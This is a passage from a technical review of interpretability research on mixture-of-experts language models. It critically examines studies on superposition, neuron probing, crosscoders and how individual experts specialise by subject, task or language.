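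Their other argument is that a feature in one expert competes for space only with the other features in that expert. But each expert also has fewer dimensions than the dense layer, which weakens the argument. If a dense layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, each feature has 99 competitors. If the features and dimensions are divided equally among four experts, each feature has only 24 competitors, but they share only 5 dimensions. For $n$ unit vectors in $m$ dimensions, a vector's squared overlaps with the whole set, including itself, add up on average to at least $n/m$. This minimum is 100/20 = 5 before the split and 25/5 = 5 after it, so each feature has fewer competitors but overlaps more with each of them. The split reduces superposition only if the MoE stores fewer features or has more dimensions in total.

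### Measuring overlap in a toy model

Chaudhari and colleagues tested the idea on a model small enough for them to measure the overlap directly. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each standing for one feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise random between 0 and 1. An expert $e$ compresses the list into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

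$$h^e = W^e x, \qquad \hat{x}^e = \text{ReLU}\left((W^e)^\top h^e + b^e\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear router selects $k$ experts for each input, and the output is a weighted sum of their reconstructions. Training minimises the squared error, and the researchers can give errors on some features more weight. The dense version is a single network of this kind without a router. Column $i$ of $W^e$, written $W_i^e$, is the direction in which expert $e$ stores feature $i$. Its length is about 1 if the expert represents the feature fully and 0 if the expert ignores it.

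The main measure is a feature's dimensionality, the share of a dimension that it has to itself:

$$D_i^e = \frac{\lVert W_i^e\rVert^2}{\sum_j \left(\hat{W}_i^e \cdot W_j^e\right)^2}$$

The hat means the vector is scaled to length one. Suppose a dense model with one dimension stores two features in opposite directions, with weights 1 and −1. For the first feature, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is $1^2 + (-1)^2 = 2$, so its dimensionality is 1/2. The second feature's dimensionality is also 1/2. Now suppose there are two experts with one dimension each, the first with weights (1, 0) and the second with weights (0, 1). Each stores one feature, with dimensionality $1/(1^2 + 0^2) = 1$.

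The improvement in this example comes from having two dimensions instead of one, and a dense model with two dimensions would also score 1 for each feature. For the input (0.8, 0.6), with biases of zero, the one-dimensional dense model computes $h = 0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$ and reconstructs the input as (0.2, 0), a squared error of 0.72. If the MoE runs only its first expert, it returns (0.8, 0), an error of 0.36. The two-dimensional dense model returns the input exactly. So the MoE reconstructs this input better than a dense model with the same number of active dimensions, but worse than one with the same total number. Chaudhari and colleagues make both comparisons in different experiments, and the results depend on which one they use.

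The first experiment used 20 features and compared a dense model with six dimensions to an MoE with the same total, split into three experts of two dimensions each, with one expert active at a time. The dense model represented 10 features and the MoE 8. In both types of model, the features' dimensionalities added up to roughly the number of dimensions. The MoE's features overlapped less because it stored fewer of them, which left each with about 0.75 of a dimension on average, compared with about 0.6 in the dense model.

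The researchers also plotted how much each feature overlaps with every other. In the dense model any two features could overlap, while in the MoE the overlaps formed separate blocks, one per expert, with zeros everywhere else. The zeros follow from the design, since features in different experts never share a hidden vector when only one expert runs. In real MoE models that run several experts at once, features from different experts can overlap in the residual stream.

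### Features per dimension, and the cost in accuracy

A second experiment used 100 equally important features and a dense model with 20 dimensions. It compared this model with three MoEs of the same total size: 4 experts of 5 dimensions with one active, 10 experts of 2 dimensions with two active, and 20 experts of 1 dimension with five active. The measure was the number of features per dimension,

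$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m}$$

where $E$ is the number of experts, $p_e$ reflects how much the model uses expert $e$, and $\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2$ adds up the squared lengths of all the feature vectors, which roughly counts the features. The dense model had the most features per dimension. The number fell as the MoEs had more and smaller experts, and Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that MoEs tend to stop at about one feature per dimension, which they call the monosemantic limit.

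A value of 1 does not rule out superposition. If a one-dimensional expert stores two features at reduced strength, with weights 0.71 and −0.71, their squared lengths sum to 1. The expert then holds one feature per dimension by this measure, although each feature has a dimensionality of only 1/2.

The paper also defines $p_e$ ambiguously, as both the probability that the model uses expert $e$ and the expert's average renormalised weight. The probabilities add up to $k$, so dividing by $k$ gives a proper average. The weights already add up to 1, so dividing by $k$ would make the result too small, by a factor of two in the second MoE and five in the third. If the researchers used the weights, part of the fall with more experts comes from the formula. The comparison between the dense model and the first MoE, where $k$ is 1, is sound either way.

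Even if the formula is right, the smallest experts have little room for superposition. In one dimension, features can only point the same way or in opposite ways, so at least two of any three must point the same way. In a larger space, many features can overlap by small amounts. The experts in current models have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so the toy result may not apply to them. The experiment also kept the routing sparsity almost constant, at 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25, so it provides little evidence about the abstract's main claim that sparser models are more monosemantic.

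The dense model's reconstruction error was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower than the MoEs' at every level of feature sparsity, but the gap narrowed with more experts. The dense model could use 20 dimensions for each input, while the MoEs used only 4 or 5 of theirs. Less overlap went together with worse reconstruction in this experiment, although Chaudhari and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the view that interpretability and capability conflict.

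### The missing phase change

In dense toy models, a small change in a feature's rarity or importance can abruptly change how the model represents it. The model can switch from not representing the feature at all to storing it in superposition or in its own dimension. Researchers call this a phase change, by analogy with physics.

Chaudhari and colleagues studied small MoEs with two or three features, experts with one or two dimensions, and at most as many experts as features. Only one expert ran at a time. For each combination of feature rarity and importance, they trained ten models and kept the best. The dense models showed clear boundaries between different ways of storing a feature. With more experts, the transitions became gradual, and one expert usually came to represent the most important feature with little overlap. When features were absent about 48% to 70% of the time, small changes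 in rarity or importance led some MoEs to store the same feature in quite different ways.

They say the patchwork appears because several ways of storing the feature give almost the same error in this range. Unstable training could also produce it, and they report in the appendix that the MoEs trained less stably than the dense models, even with the best of ten runs. So the result may partly reflect how hard it is to find the best MoE rather than what the best MoE looks like.

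This experiment held the number of active dimensions equal, so a model with three experts had three times as many total dimensions as the dense one. It is the paper's only direct test of routing sparsity, and the average error did fall as the number of experts grew. One would expect the lower overlap given the extra dimensions, but it is still relevant to real models because engineers use MoE layers to add parameters without adding computation.

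### How far toy experts get towards one feature per dimension

In theory an MoE could avoid superposition completely. If no input has more than $a$ active features, and each expert has at least $a$ dimensions, the model could have a separate expert for every combination of $a$ features. For 100 features and at most 5 active at once, this would take about 75 million experts.

Trained toy models fell far short of this. In one test with 100 features, Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models, each with ten experts of ten dimensions. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 stored no features monosemantically, 387 stored one, 138 stored two, and 14 stored more, an average of 0.7 per ten-dimensional expert. When the researchers set the initial router so that each expert began with its own group of features, the average rose to 1.0. In a smaller model where all the features were equally important, the experts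 stored every feature in superposition.

The few monosemantic features matched the routing. With ordinary random initialization, experts that stored one such feature processed about 10% of inputs overall, 18% of those in which their feature was active, and 67% of those in which it was the only active feature. An expert therefore tends to give an important feature its own direction when the router already sends that expert inputs containing the feature. This finding is more modest and more convincing than the general claim about monosemanticity.

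Chaudhari and colleagues use "more monosemantic" to mean less overlap between features. Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition, so the toy results don't predict anything about single neurons, which the next study measured.

### Probing single neurons in real models

Herbst and colleagues compared six MoE and six dense language models. They tested each model for 58 concepts using k-sparse probing, described earlier, with between 1 and 64 neurons. The concepts were 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX documents, 20 elements of computer code, and 10 surface properties, such as containing a digit. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. They trained probes on three quarters of the tokens and tested them on the rest.

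In a dense model they trained a probe for each layer. In an MoE model they trained one for each expert in each layer, using only the tokens that the router had sent to that expert. For each concept and number of neurons, the reported result is the best score anywhere in the model. The score is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of real cases that the probe finds):

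$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Here "monosemantic" means that a single neuron predicts a concept almost as well as many neurons do.

By this standard the MoE models did better in every comparison. Their best single neurons often scored close to the maximum, while the dense models started lower and improved as the probes used more neurons. The averages in the plots all lie roughly between 0.8 and 1, so the dense models' best neurons also predicted fairly well. OLMoE scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model with a similar number of total parameters and seven times as many active ones. The researchers take this as strong evidence that sparse routing matters more than size.

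Among the MoE models, scores rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral, the least sparse, had noticeably lower scores than Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the sparsest. The differences were small, however, with averages between about 0.90 and 1 at every level of sparsity. In a preprint, Herbst and colleagues called the lower polysemanticity "a direct result of architectural sparsity". In the version published at the ICML conference, they claim only that sparsity explains it better than total parameter count alone.

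### Whether the probing comparison is fair

The researchers collected balanced samples, but the router then divided them among the experts. An expert that mostly handles numbers will receive far more tokens with digits than without. Suppose 90% of its tokens contain digits. A probe that always predicts "yes" has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 1.8/1.9, or about 0.95. The same useless probe would score 0.67 on the balanced sample that a dense layer processes.

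Herbst and colleagues don't mention any rebalancing after this step in the method section or the appendices. They acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter, but they don't report what share of each expert's tokens had the concept. If the imbalance is large, an expert can score high with one neuron and hardly improve with 64, which is the pattern they interpret as evidence of monosemantic neurons. In that case, the router would have separated the concept, and the neurons inside the expert might be as polysemantic as any others.

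Choosing the best expert adds another advantage, which grows as routing becomes sparser. The following table shows how many probes the best score is chosen from at each number of neurons, and how many of the 5,000 tokens each probe would have if the router spread them evenly. The figures are calculated from the models' published layer and expert counts.

| Model | Routing sparsity | Competing probes | Tokens per probe | Of these, for testing |
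|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | none | 32 | 5,000 | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 1,250 | about 310 |
| OLMoE | 0.125 | 1,024 | 625 | about 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | about 0.06 | 6,144 | about 310 | about 78 |

The best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Suppose every one-neuron probe in Qwen3-30B-A3B had a true accuracy of 90%. Each probe's chance of getting all 78 test tokens right would be $0.9^{78}$, or about 0.00027. Among 6,144 probes with independent errors, one or two would get a perfect score by luck. In OLMo-7B, with 1,250 test tokens per layer, the best of 32 equally accurate probes would almost never score above 93%.

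Real experts differ in accuracy and receive very different numbers of tokens, so this calculation only illustrates the possible size of the effect. It also assumes that the researchers chose the best expert by its score on the test tokens. They describe training and test tokens, but no third set for making this choice. Both problems would make MoE models look more monosemantic than dense ones, and searching over more and smaller experts would also produce a trend with sparsity, even if the neurons were equally polysemantic in all the models.

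The comparison with OLMo-7B doesn't solve this, because it controls for the number of parameters but not the number of candidates. OLMoE has about a million neurons (1,024 experts with 1,024 neurons each), while OLMo-7B has about 350,000. Some of the other pairs differ in further ways. For example, Mixtral is paired with the dense model Pythia-12B, which comes from another family and uses a different activation function.

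A fairer test would sample equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept after routing, and choose the best expert using different tokens from those used for the final score. Dividing each dense layer into as many random blocks of neurons as there are experts would show how much of the result comes from having more parts to choose from. The test could also give the dense blocks the same subsets of tokens that the experts receive. Nobody seems to have published such a test, a replication of the study, or any other reply to it.

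A perfect score would show that the neuron is enough to detect the concept, but not that it is monosemantic, since it could also respond to other things. Suppose a neuron responds to digits and also to chess openings, which make up 0.1% of other tokens. A sample of 2,500 tokens without digits would contain two or three about chess openings, too few to affect the score. Superposition mostly involves rare features, which the probes can hardly detect. Most of the 58 concepts are common ones, such as nouns, capital letters and function calls.

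Many experts can also have good neurons for the same concept. For each concept and layer, Herbst and colleagues counted the experts that scored at least 95% as high as the best one, and sometimes found a few dozen. This could be another effect of unbalanced samples. If the scores are right, the MoE model stores several copies of such concepts, so finding one clean neuron doesn't show everywhere the concept is stored.

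The results may still be useful in practice. If a researcher knows which expert is running, one neuron may be enough to tell whether the token is a numeral, even if that neuron would be ambiguous across all text. Herbst and colleagues also use the results to label whole experts, and they don't claim that superposition disappears. But their figures don't distinguish the router's contribution from a change in how the neurons store features.

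### Counting features in a dense model and an MoE

A crosscoder avoids choosing concepts in advance. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, with one list of feature activations and a separate set of decoder vectors for each model. If feature $i$ has activation $f_i(x)$ on input $x$, the reconstruction for model $A$ is

$$\hat{x}^A = \sum_i f_i(x)\,W_i^A$$

and the reconstruction for model $B$ uses the same $f_i(x)$ with the vectors $W_i^B$. A feature that only one model represents should have a vector close to zero for the other.

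Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a dense model and an MoE with five layers each and equal numbers of active parameters. The training text was about a billion tokens, divided equally between scientific papers, computer code and simple English stories. They then trained a crosscoder on the outputs of the third layer of both models, and it explained about 87% of the variance in the activations. They sorted its features by the relative lengths of the two decoder vectors:

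$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert W_i^{\text{dense}}\rVert - \lVert W_i^{\text{MoE}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert W_i^{\text{dense}}\rVert, \lVert W_i^{\text{MoE}}\rVert\right)} + 1\right)$$

They counted 910 features with values below 0.3 as MoE-only, 3,226 with values above 0.7 as dense-only, and the 18,940 in between as shared. A feature labelled "only" can still be present in both models. For example, a feature whose vector has length 1 in the dense model and 0.5 in the MoE has a value of 0.75, so it counts as dense-only even though the MoE represents it half as strongly.

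Finding fewer features specific to the MoE would be consistent with the toy model, in which the MoE stored 8 features and the dense model 10. But a crosscoder's feature count depends on how it was trained, and the researchers had trouble training this one. Their first version classified many features as shared even though the features' vectors in the two models pointed in unrelated directions. They then forced some features to have identical vectors in both models, and had to use a much stronger penalty on those features than earlier work recommends. For the other features classified as shared, the two models' vectors still had low similarity, and some pairs pointed in exactly opposite directions.

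Unrelated directions don't necessarily indicate different features. The two models were trained from scratch and nothing made them use the same coordinates, so both could represent "inside a comment" along unrelated directions. For the same reason, forcing two such models to use identical vectors may hide features they share. The values of $\Delta$ also didn't fall into three clear groups, as they usually do when researchers compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, so the counts depend heavily on the cutoffs the researchers chose.

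The MoE-only features were active more often than the shared ones, and the dense-only features less often. A feature that is active on more tokens would normally count as more general, so this also counts against the paper's conclusion that the MoE has more specialised features and the dense model more general ones. In this study, a "monosemantic" feature would be one in the crosscoder's dictionary that responds to a single concept, but Chaudhari and colleagues did not examine what the features respond to and leave that to future work.

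## What individual experts specialise in

What kind of work an expert does is a separate question from how it stores features, and researchers have proposed four answers. An expert might cover a broad subject such as biology or law. It might handle particular tokens or grammatical positions, whatever the subject. It might do one narrow job, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, the markup language for mathematical documents. Or it might respond to a collection of unrelated things, such as bruises, computer code and diodes.

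### Subjects or syntax

The debate began with reports that developers published alongside their models in 2024, which Herbst and colleagues divide into two groups. The reports on OLMoE and DeepSeek's models described experts that specialise in broad subjects, while those on Mixtral and OpenMoE, another early open model, found that experts respond mostly to tokens and syntax. Mixtral's choice of experts had no obvious relation to a text's topic. OpenMoE's router often sent a token to the same experts whatever the context, and these assignments settled early in training.

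The OLMoE developers measured specialisation as the share of a subject's tokens that the router sends to an expert. OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts per layer, so an expert that didn't specialise would process 12.5% of the tokens in any subject. Another method compares the subject's share of the expert's tokens with its share of all text. If an expert processes 12.5% of all tokens but 25% of those in computer code, then code is also twice as common among its tokens as in the text overall. The two comparisons always give the same ratio, so the choice between them can't explain why the developers disagreed, but the size of the experts might. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer and runs two, so each must handle a quarter of all tokens on average, which leaves little room for narrow specialisation.

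But in models with more experts, the experts don't always have clear subjects either. Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, using about ten million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, a public collection of text sorted by source. A few experts received far more than their share of code from GitHub or papers from arXiv, but for most pairs of expert and source, the expert received close to its share. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that the sources are only a rough substitute for subjects. Still, if most experts covered one subject each, at least some sources should have gone mainly to a few experts.

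### Labels from an expert's strongest examples

Herbst and colleagues think both camps were looking at the wrong scale, and that experts specialise in narrow tasks. Their evidence is a set of automatically written labels. They took one random 32-token passage from each of about 62,500 documents. For each expert, they scored every passage by the length of the longest vector the expert added to the residual stream at any token, the measure of activity introduced earlier.

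They kept the 40 highest-scoring passages for each expert. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a language model, read 20 of them and the words that the logit lens showed the expert promoting at its strongest tokens. It wrote a label of 3 to 12 words for the expert. Gemini then judged whether the label fitted ten of the remaining passages and ten passages on which other experts in the layer had been active.

Herbst and colleagues labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of ERNIE-4.5 and three of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 were often above 0.9. Answering "yes" every time would score 0.67. Some experts work on parts of words. One in an early layer of OLMoE is active on "amine" in "glutamine" and promotes fragments that could continue a rare chemical term. Others specialise in a subject, such as patents, role-playing games or the administrative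 geography of Iran. An expert in OLMoE's last layer promotes the closing braces of LaTeX expressions, and its label had a perfect F1 score.

The low scores mostly came from labels that were too specific. One label was "Predicts achievement and overcoming verbs following modal verbs, adverbs, and infinitives", because a few of the 20 passages contained words like "defeat" and "prevail". But the expert also promotes ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call", so the label matched only one of the ten test passages and scored 0.18.

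A label can also be wrong despite a high score. Expert 60 in one of OLMoE's middle layers has the label "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", with a score of 0.88. Herbst and colleagues examined it more closely and concluded that it detects letter patterns common in such names, such as "iy" and "uru". The passages it responds to most strongly include one about the website GuruFocus. The label scored well because names and letter patterns usually occur together in the Pile, so a test on passages from the same collection can't show which of the two the expert detects.

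### How narrow the outputs are

Labels depend on a language model's choice of words, so Herbst and colleagues also measured specialisation numerically. They sorted OLMoE's vocabulary into clusters of similar tokens, from 10 large clusters to 5,000 small ones. For each expert, they computed the distribution $P$ of its tokens over the clusters and compared it with the layer's average distribution $Q$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

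$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(P\,\Vert\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

$D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The score $S$ is 0 if the expert matches the layer average and 1 if the two distributions have no cluster in common. With two clusters, an expert that has 90% of its tokens in one of them, in a layer that divides evenly, scores about 0.15. Herbst and colleagues subtracted the score that an expert would get by drawing the same number of tokens at random. They computed one score for the tokens that the router sends to the expert and another for the tokens that the expert's output promotes. These are the results for three experts, with 10 clusters and with 5,000:

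| Expert in OLMoE | Score of its label | Tokens received (10 / 5,000) | Tokens promoted (10 / 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets | 1.00 | 0.012 / 0.065 | 0.049 / 0.349 |
| Role-playing games | 0.82 | 0.028 / 0.102 | 0.106 / 0.417 |
| Names or letter patterns | 0.88 | 0.112 / 0.176 | 0.033 / 0.130 |

Experts' specialisation in the tokens they receive rose in the early layers, and rose again more strongly in the middle layers. Their specialisation in the tokens they promote rose sharply in the late layers, where it was much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10. Herbst and colleagues conclude that late experts perform narrow tasks rather than represent broad subjects.

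Comparing coarse and fine clusters can't support this conclusion, because dividing clusters more finely can only raise the divergence or leave it unchanged. Small exceptions are possible because the researchers clustered the vocabulary afresh for each number of clusters. Subtracting the random score corrects for small samples but not for this effect. The ten coarse clusters also don't correspond to subjects (one consists of word stems such as "analys" and "correl"), so a biology expert wouldn't necessarily score highly on them.

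The role-playing expert also complicates the distinction between tasks and subjects. It covers a single subject, yet its scores follow the same pattern as those of the LaTeX expert, which performs a formatting operation. The role-playing expert mostly receives words that are common in any text, like "and", "of" and "into", but its strongest examples come from texts about games. A score based on token identity doesn't capture that context. The measurements show that late experts promote much narrower sets of words than their inputs would suggest, but not whether a subject or an operation unites those words.

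### The trigger–target test

To check that experts do what their labels describe, Herbst and colleagues had a language model write new sentences from the labels alone. Each sentence has a trigger word, at which the expert should be active, and a target word, which the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is the last "the" and the target is "room". They used 20 such sentences for each of 30 randomly chosen experts in OLMoE and ranked all the experts in the layer by direct logit attribution to the target. In most cases the labelled expert was among the top eight. In 80% of cases where the sentence was written for another expert, the router did not select the labelled expert.

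Both figures need comparing with chance. OLMoE runs eight experts per layer, and the others contribute zero, so any expert that runs and raises the target's logit must be in the top eight. If routing were unrelated to the labels, the router would still leave out a given expert about 87.5% of the time, so the 80% isn't evidence of selectivity. More usefully, the router consistently selected the expert on sentences written for it, compared with 12.5% of the time by chance. The labels therefore predict routing on new text, and the selected experts usually shift the logits in the predicted direction.

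Herbst and colleagues call the test causal, but they didn't remove any experts. Direct logit attribution splits an output the model has already produced into contributions from its parts. It can't show whether the model would still have predicted "room" without the expert, since another expert or a later layer might have supplied the word.

### RouterInterp and unrelated collections of features

Text contains far more fine-grained categories, such as anatomy, case citations or C++ directives, than a layer has experts, so Lasy and colleagues argue that each expert must handle many. Their superposed specialisation hypothesis is that the categories sharing an expert are largely unrelated, rather than belonging to one subject.

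They give two reasons to expect this. First, categories that seldom occur together can share an expert's neurons with little interference, as features in superposition do. Second, load balancing pushes tokens on one subject towards different experts, as the earlier legal example showed, but only if each training batch covers few subjects. OLMoE's batches contain four million tokens, enough for a thousand texts of 4,000 tokens each, so the second reason is weak for OLMoE unless training balances the load over much smaller portions.

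Their method, RouterInterp, describes when the router selects an expert, not what the expert does afterwards. For each expert they define a margin,

$$m_i(x) = s_i(x) - \tau_i(x)$$

where $s_i$ is the expert's score and $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The router selects the expert when the margin is positive. They then estimate how much each active feature $f$ of a sparse autoencoder contributes to the margin:

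$$c_{if}(x) = z_f\, d_f^\top \nabla_x m_i(x)$$

Here $z_f$ is the feature's activation and $d_f$ is its direction in the residual stream. Suppose the margin is 0.4 and a feature with activation 2 adds 0.3 to it per unit of activation. The feature contributes 0.6. Without it, the margin would be about −0.2, so the router would not select the expert.

Some features raise the margin on almost every token and do little to explain when the router picks the expert. To discount these, Lasy and colleagues take a feature's average positive contribution on tokens where the router selects the expert and subtract the average on tokens where it doesn't. They assign each feature to at most one expert and keep the top 45 features for each expert. For each feature, the language model Claude Sonnet 5 reads passages in which the feature was active, some where the router selected the expert and some where it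 didn't. It then writes a single description that merges similar patterns and lists the distinct ones.

The description of one expert in the middle of gpt-oss-20b covers words for injuries such as "bruised", code and mathematical notation, the last fragments of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes and resistors. To score each description, another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, used it to try to pick out the 15 passages in every 100 that contained tokens sent to the expert. Always answering "yes" would give an F1 score of 0.26.

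| What the description is based on | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| The passages with the largest effect (the method of Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Sparse autoencoder features (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

On gpt-oss-20b, RouterInterp scored about 65% higher than token counts. (Lasy and colleagues gave 57% in the abstract on the ICML website.) The features account for much of the gain, since a language model that read the expert's activating passages without the features scored only 0.42. In a small check, two people agreed with each other on 81% of judgements, and people agreed with the scoring model on 86%.

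The descriptions still miss a lot. With a slightly different autoencoder, which gave almost the same F1 score, average precision on gpt-oss-20b was 0.47 and recall was 0.64, so roughly half of the passages that fitted a description didn't involve the expert, and about a third of the passages that did involve the expert didn't fit its description.

### Counting the topics in one expert

The most direct test of the hypothesis uses each expert's 20 most predictive features. Lasy and colleagues had a language model describe each feature, sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters, and counted how many clusters each expert's features fell into. If an expert covered one coherent subject, they argue, the count would be 1. With 50 clusters of equal size, 20 features assigned at random would occupy on average

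$$50\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

clusters. The actual averages were 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. An expert's features are thus more closely related than a random selection, but they range well beyond one cluster.

The rule that each feature belongs to at most one expert could raise this count. Suppose legal text makes the router select eight experts in OLMoE, and the same 20 legal features raise all eight margins. Without the rule, each expert would have all 20 features and a count close to 1. With it, each expert would keep only two or three of them, and other features that predict its selection would fill the rest of its list. The effect may be smaller than this, because the OLMoE autoencoder has 512 features per expert and the gpt-oss autoencoder has 4,096, so an expert that loses some legal features may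 have others left. Lasy and colleagues use the rule to isolate what distinguishes the experts from each other, which is reasonable for writing descriptions. But in this test it removes the features that experts with a common subject would share, and they don't report a count without it.

The two reference values are also uncertain. A medical expert could have features for anatomy, diseases and surgical procedures in three different clusters, so requiring a count of 1 is too strict a test of whether an expert covers a single subject. The count expected from random assignment is lower if the clusters differ in size. It would be about 15.3 if ten of the 50 clusters contained half of the features. Shuffling the real features among the experts would give the right figure. Even with generous allowances, 11 clusters is hard to reconcile with one subject per expert. It is much less certain that the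 collections are as unrelated as the hypothesis requires.

Lasy and colleagues also point out that routing depends on many features at once. In the middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, a probe predicted the selected experts with an F1 score of 0.19 when it could use only each token's strongest feature, and 0.73 when it could use 128. But the score would also rise if the autoencoder had split one subject into many narrow features, so the increase isn't evidence that the features are unrelated.

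### Why the two studies disagree

In studies of the same model, OLMoE, Herbst and colleagues conclude that most experts have one describable function, while Lasy and colleagues conclude that they have many. Much of the disagreement comes from which tokens they examined. Herbst and colleagues based each expert's label on the 40 passages out of 62,500 (0.06%) where its output was largest. An OLMoE expert processes one token in eight on average, so it probably runs somewhere in most of the 62,500 passages. RouterInterp is meant to predict all of this activity, including the many tokens on which the expert adds little.

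The bracket-closing expert shows how both could be right. It receives all kinds of tokens, but its strongest outputs occur inside LaTeX expressions. "Closes LaTeX brackets" therefore describes where it has the strongest effect well, but not when the router selects it. Its many small contributions across ordinary text could still matter more to the model's predictions than a few large ones in mathematics papers.

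The scores are also on different scales. Suppose a label fits 90% of the passages that involve an expert and 20% of those that don't. With ten passages of each kind, as in the study by Herbst and colleagues, its F1 score is 0.86. With 15 and 85, as in the study by Lasy and colleagues, the same label scores 0.59, because the larger number of passages that don't involve the expert produces more false matches. Lasy and colleagues also told their scoring model to be stricter about context. When they reran Herbst and colleagues' method under their own conditions, 19% of the OLMoE labels scored exactly zero because they were too narrow. So an expert whose label scored highly in the study by Herbst and colleagues may still have more than one job, and a label that scored low in the rerun may still be right about the strongest examples.

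### Subject preferences inside mixed experts

An expert can do many things and still have favourite subjects. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked for subjects among the neurons inside the experts of six models. They scored neuron $j$ of expert $i$ on a set of texts $D$ by the total size of what it adds to the residual stream:

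$$I_{ij}(D) = \Big(\sum_{x \in D} \big[g_i(x)\,h_{ij}(x)\big]^2\Big)^{1/2} \lVert w_{ij}\rVert$$

Here $h_{ij}$ is the neuron's activity and $w_{ij}$ is its column in the expert's output matrix. The texts covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. For each, Zhou and colleagues selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer. The sets overlapped by 58–74% for two samples on the same subject and by 15–24% for samples on different subjects. Random sets would overlap by about 6%.

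For a given subject, 13–23% of the experts held 66–83% of the neurons selected only for that subject. In new text, these experts received a larger share of the routing on their own subject than on the others, by 4 percentage points in the weakest model and 26 in the strongest. Some agreement with routing is automatic because the importance score includes the routing weight. After Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often the router uses each expert, the correlation between an expert's neurons and its routing preference fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38, but remained positive in every model.

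This explains how the developers in 2024 could find both subject preferences and no clear specialisation by subject. An expert may get more medical text than its neighbours because it contains more neurons that matter for medicine, even though most of its neurons and tokens have to do with something else. Part of the overlap between subjects also comes from tokens that occur in every subject, which fits the reports that emphasised tokens and syntax.

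The format of a text also mattered. Zhou and colleagues found that the neuron sets for multiple-choice questions and free text in the same subject or language overlapped by only 35%, while the sets for two samples in the same format overlapped by 61–67%. Studies that compare subjects using a single format can therefore make experts look more general than they are.

### Experts that run in every subject

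That problem is relevant to *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026), which argues that MoE models rely on a "standing committee" of experts whatever the domain. The paper divides the subjects of MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, into nine groups and ranks the experts in each layer by their average routing weight in each group. An expert becomes a candidate if it is among the top $k$ in more than 80% of the groups, meaning at least eight of the nine. The committee consists of the candidates that no other candidate beats on both average rank and steadiness of rank. If one candidate had the best values for both, it would be the whole committee, so the size of a committee doesn't show how many experts are in general use.

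MMLU's questions are multiple-choice in every subject, so an expert that processes the layout of answer options, or the ordinary words of exam English, would be a candidate for the committee even if it were rarely active in novels or code. Load balancing also makes a universal committee unlikely. If a model used all its experts equally over its training text, no expert could be used more than average in every part of that text. A committee must therefore reflect either imperfect balancing or something that the test questions have in common but the training text as a whole doesn't.

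*MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) also found that routing was concentrated in a few experts, but within individual subjects. It studied DeepSeekMoE, which has 64 routed experts per layer and selects six for each token. In English books, French questions and school mathematics, a small number of experts accounted for more than half of the routing decisions, and most others showed little activity specific to the subject. Because training penalised uneven use of experts, this concentration suggests that different subjects rely on different experts.

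Chaudhari and colleagues also claim that one expert is nearly enough. They compared the output of the top-ranked expert with the combined output of all six and found cosine similarities as high as 0.95 in some layers. But they added the residual stream to both outputs before comparing them, and it can be so much larger than what the experts add that the similarity is high even when the experts' contributions differ. For example, if the residual stream is (10, 0), the six experts together add (0, 3) and the top expert alone adds (0, −1), then the two updates point in opposite directions, but the cosine similarity between the totals, (10, 3) and (10, −1), is 0.92.

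The model's predictions provide better evidence, since perplexity rose by only about 5% when one routed expert ran instead of six. It isn't clear whether the 5% refers to perplexity or to its logarithm, which the paper plots. If the logarithm rises by 5% from 2.0, perplexity rises by about 11%. The model also has two shared experts, so three experts were still running. The result suggests that the lower-ranked experts contribute little to the average prediction, but an expert with a rarely needed function could matter a great deal on a few tokens and hardly affect the average.

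### Languages

The clearest preferences researchers have found are for languages. In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) used translations of the same sentences to vary the language while keeping the subject constant. They averaged the router's probabilities over each sentence in four models and measured how far the routing for each language diverged from the routing for English. The divergence was high in the first and last layers and much lower in the middle layers. Models therefore use different experts to read and write different languages, but share many experts across languages in the middle layers. In the last layers, tokens of a non-English text went to the same few experts much more consistently than English tokens did, perhaps because training on mostly English text had spread English over many experts.

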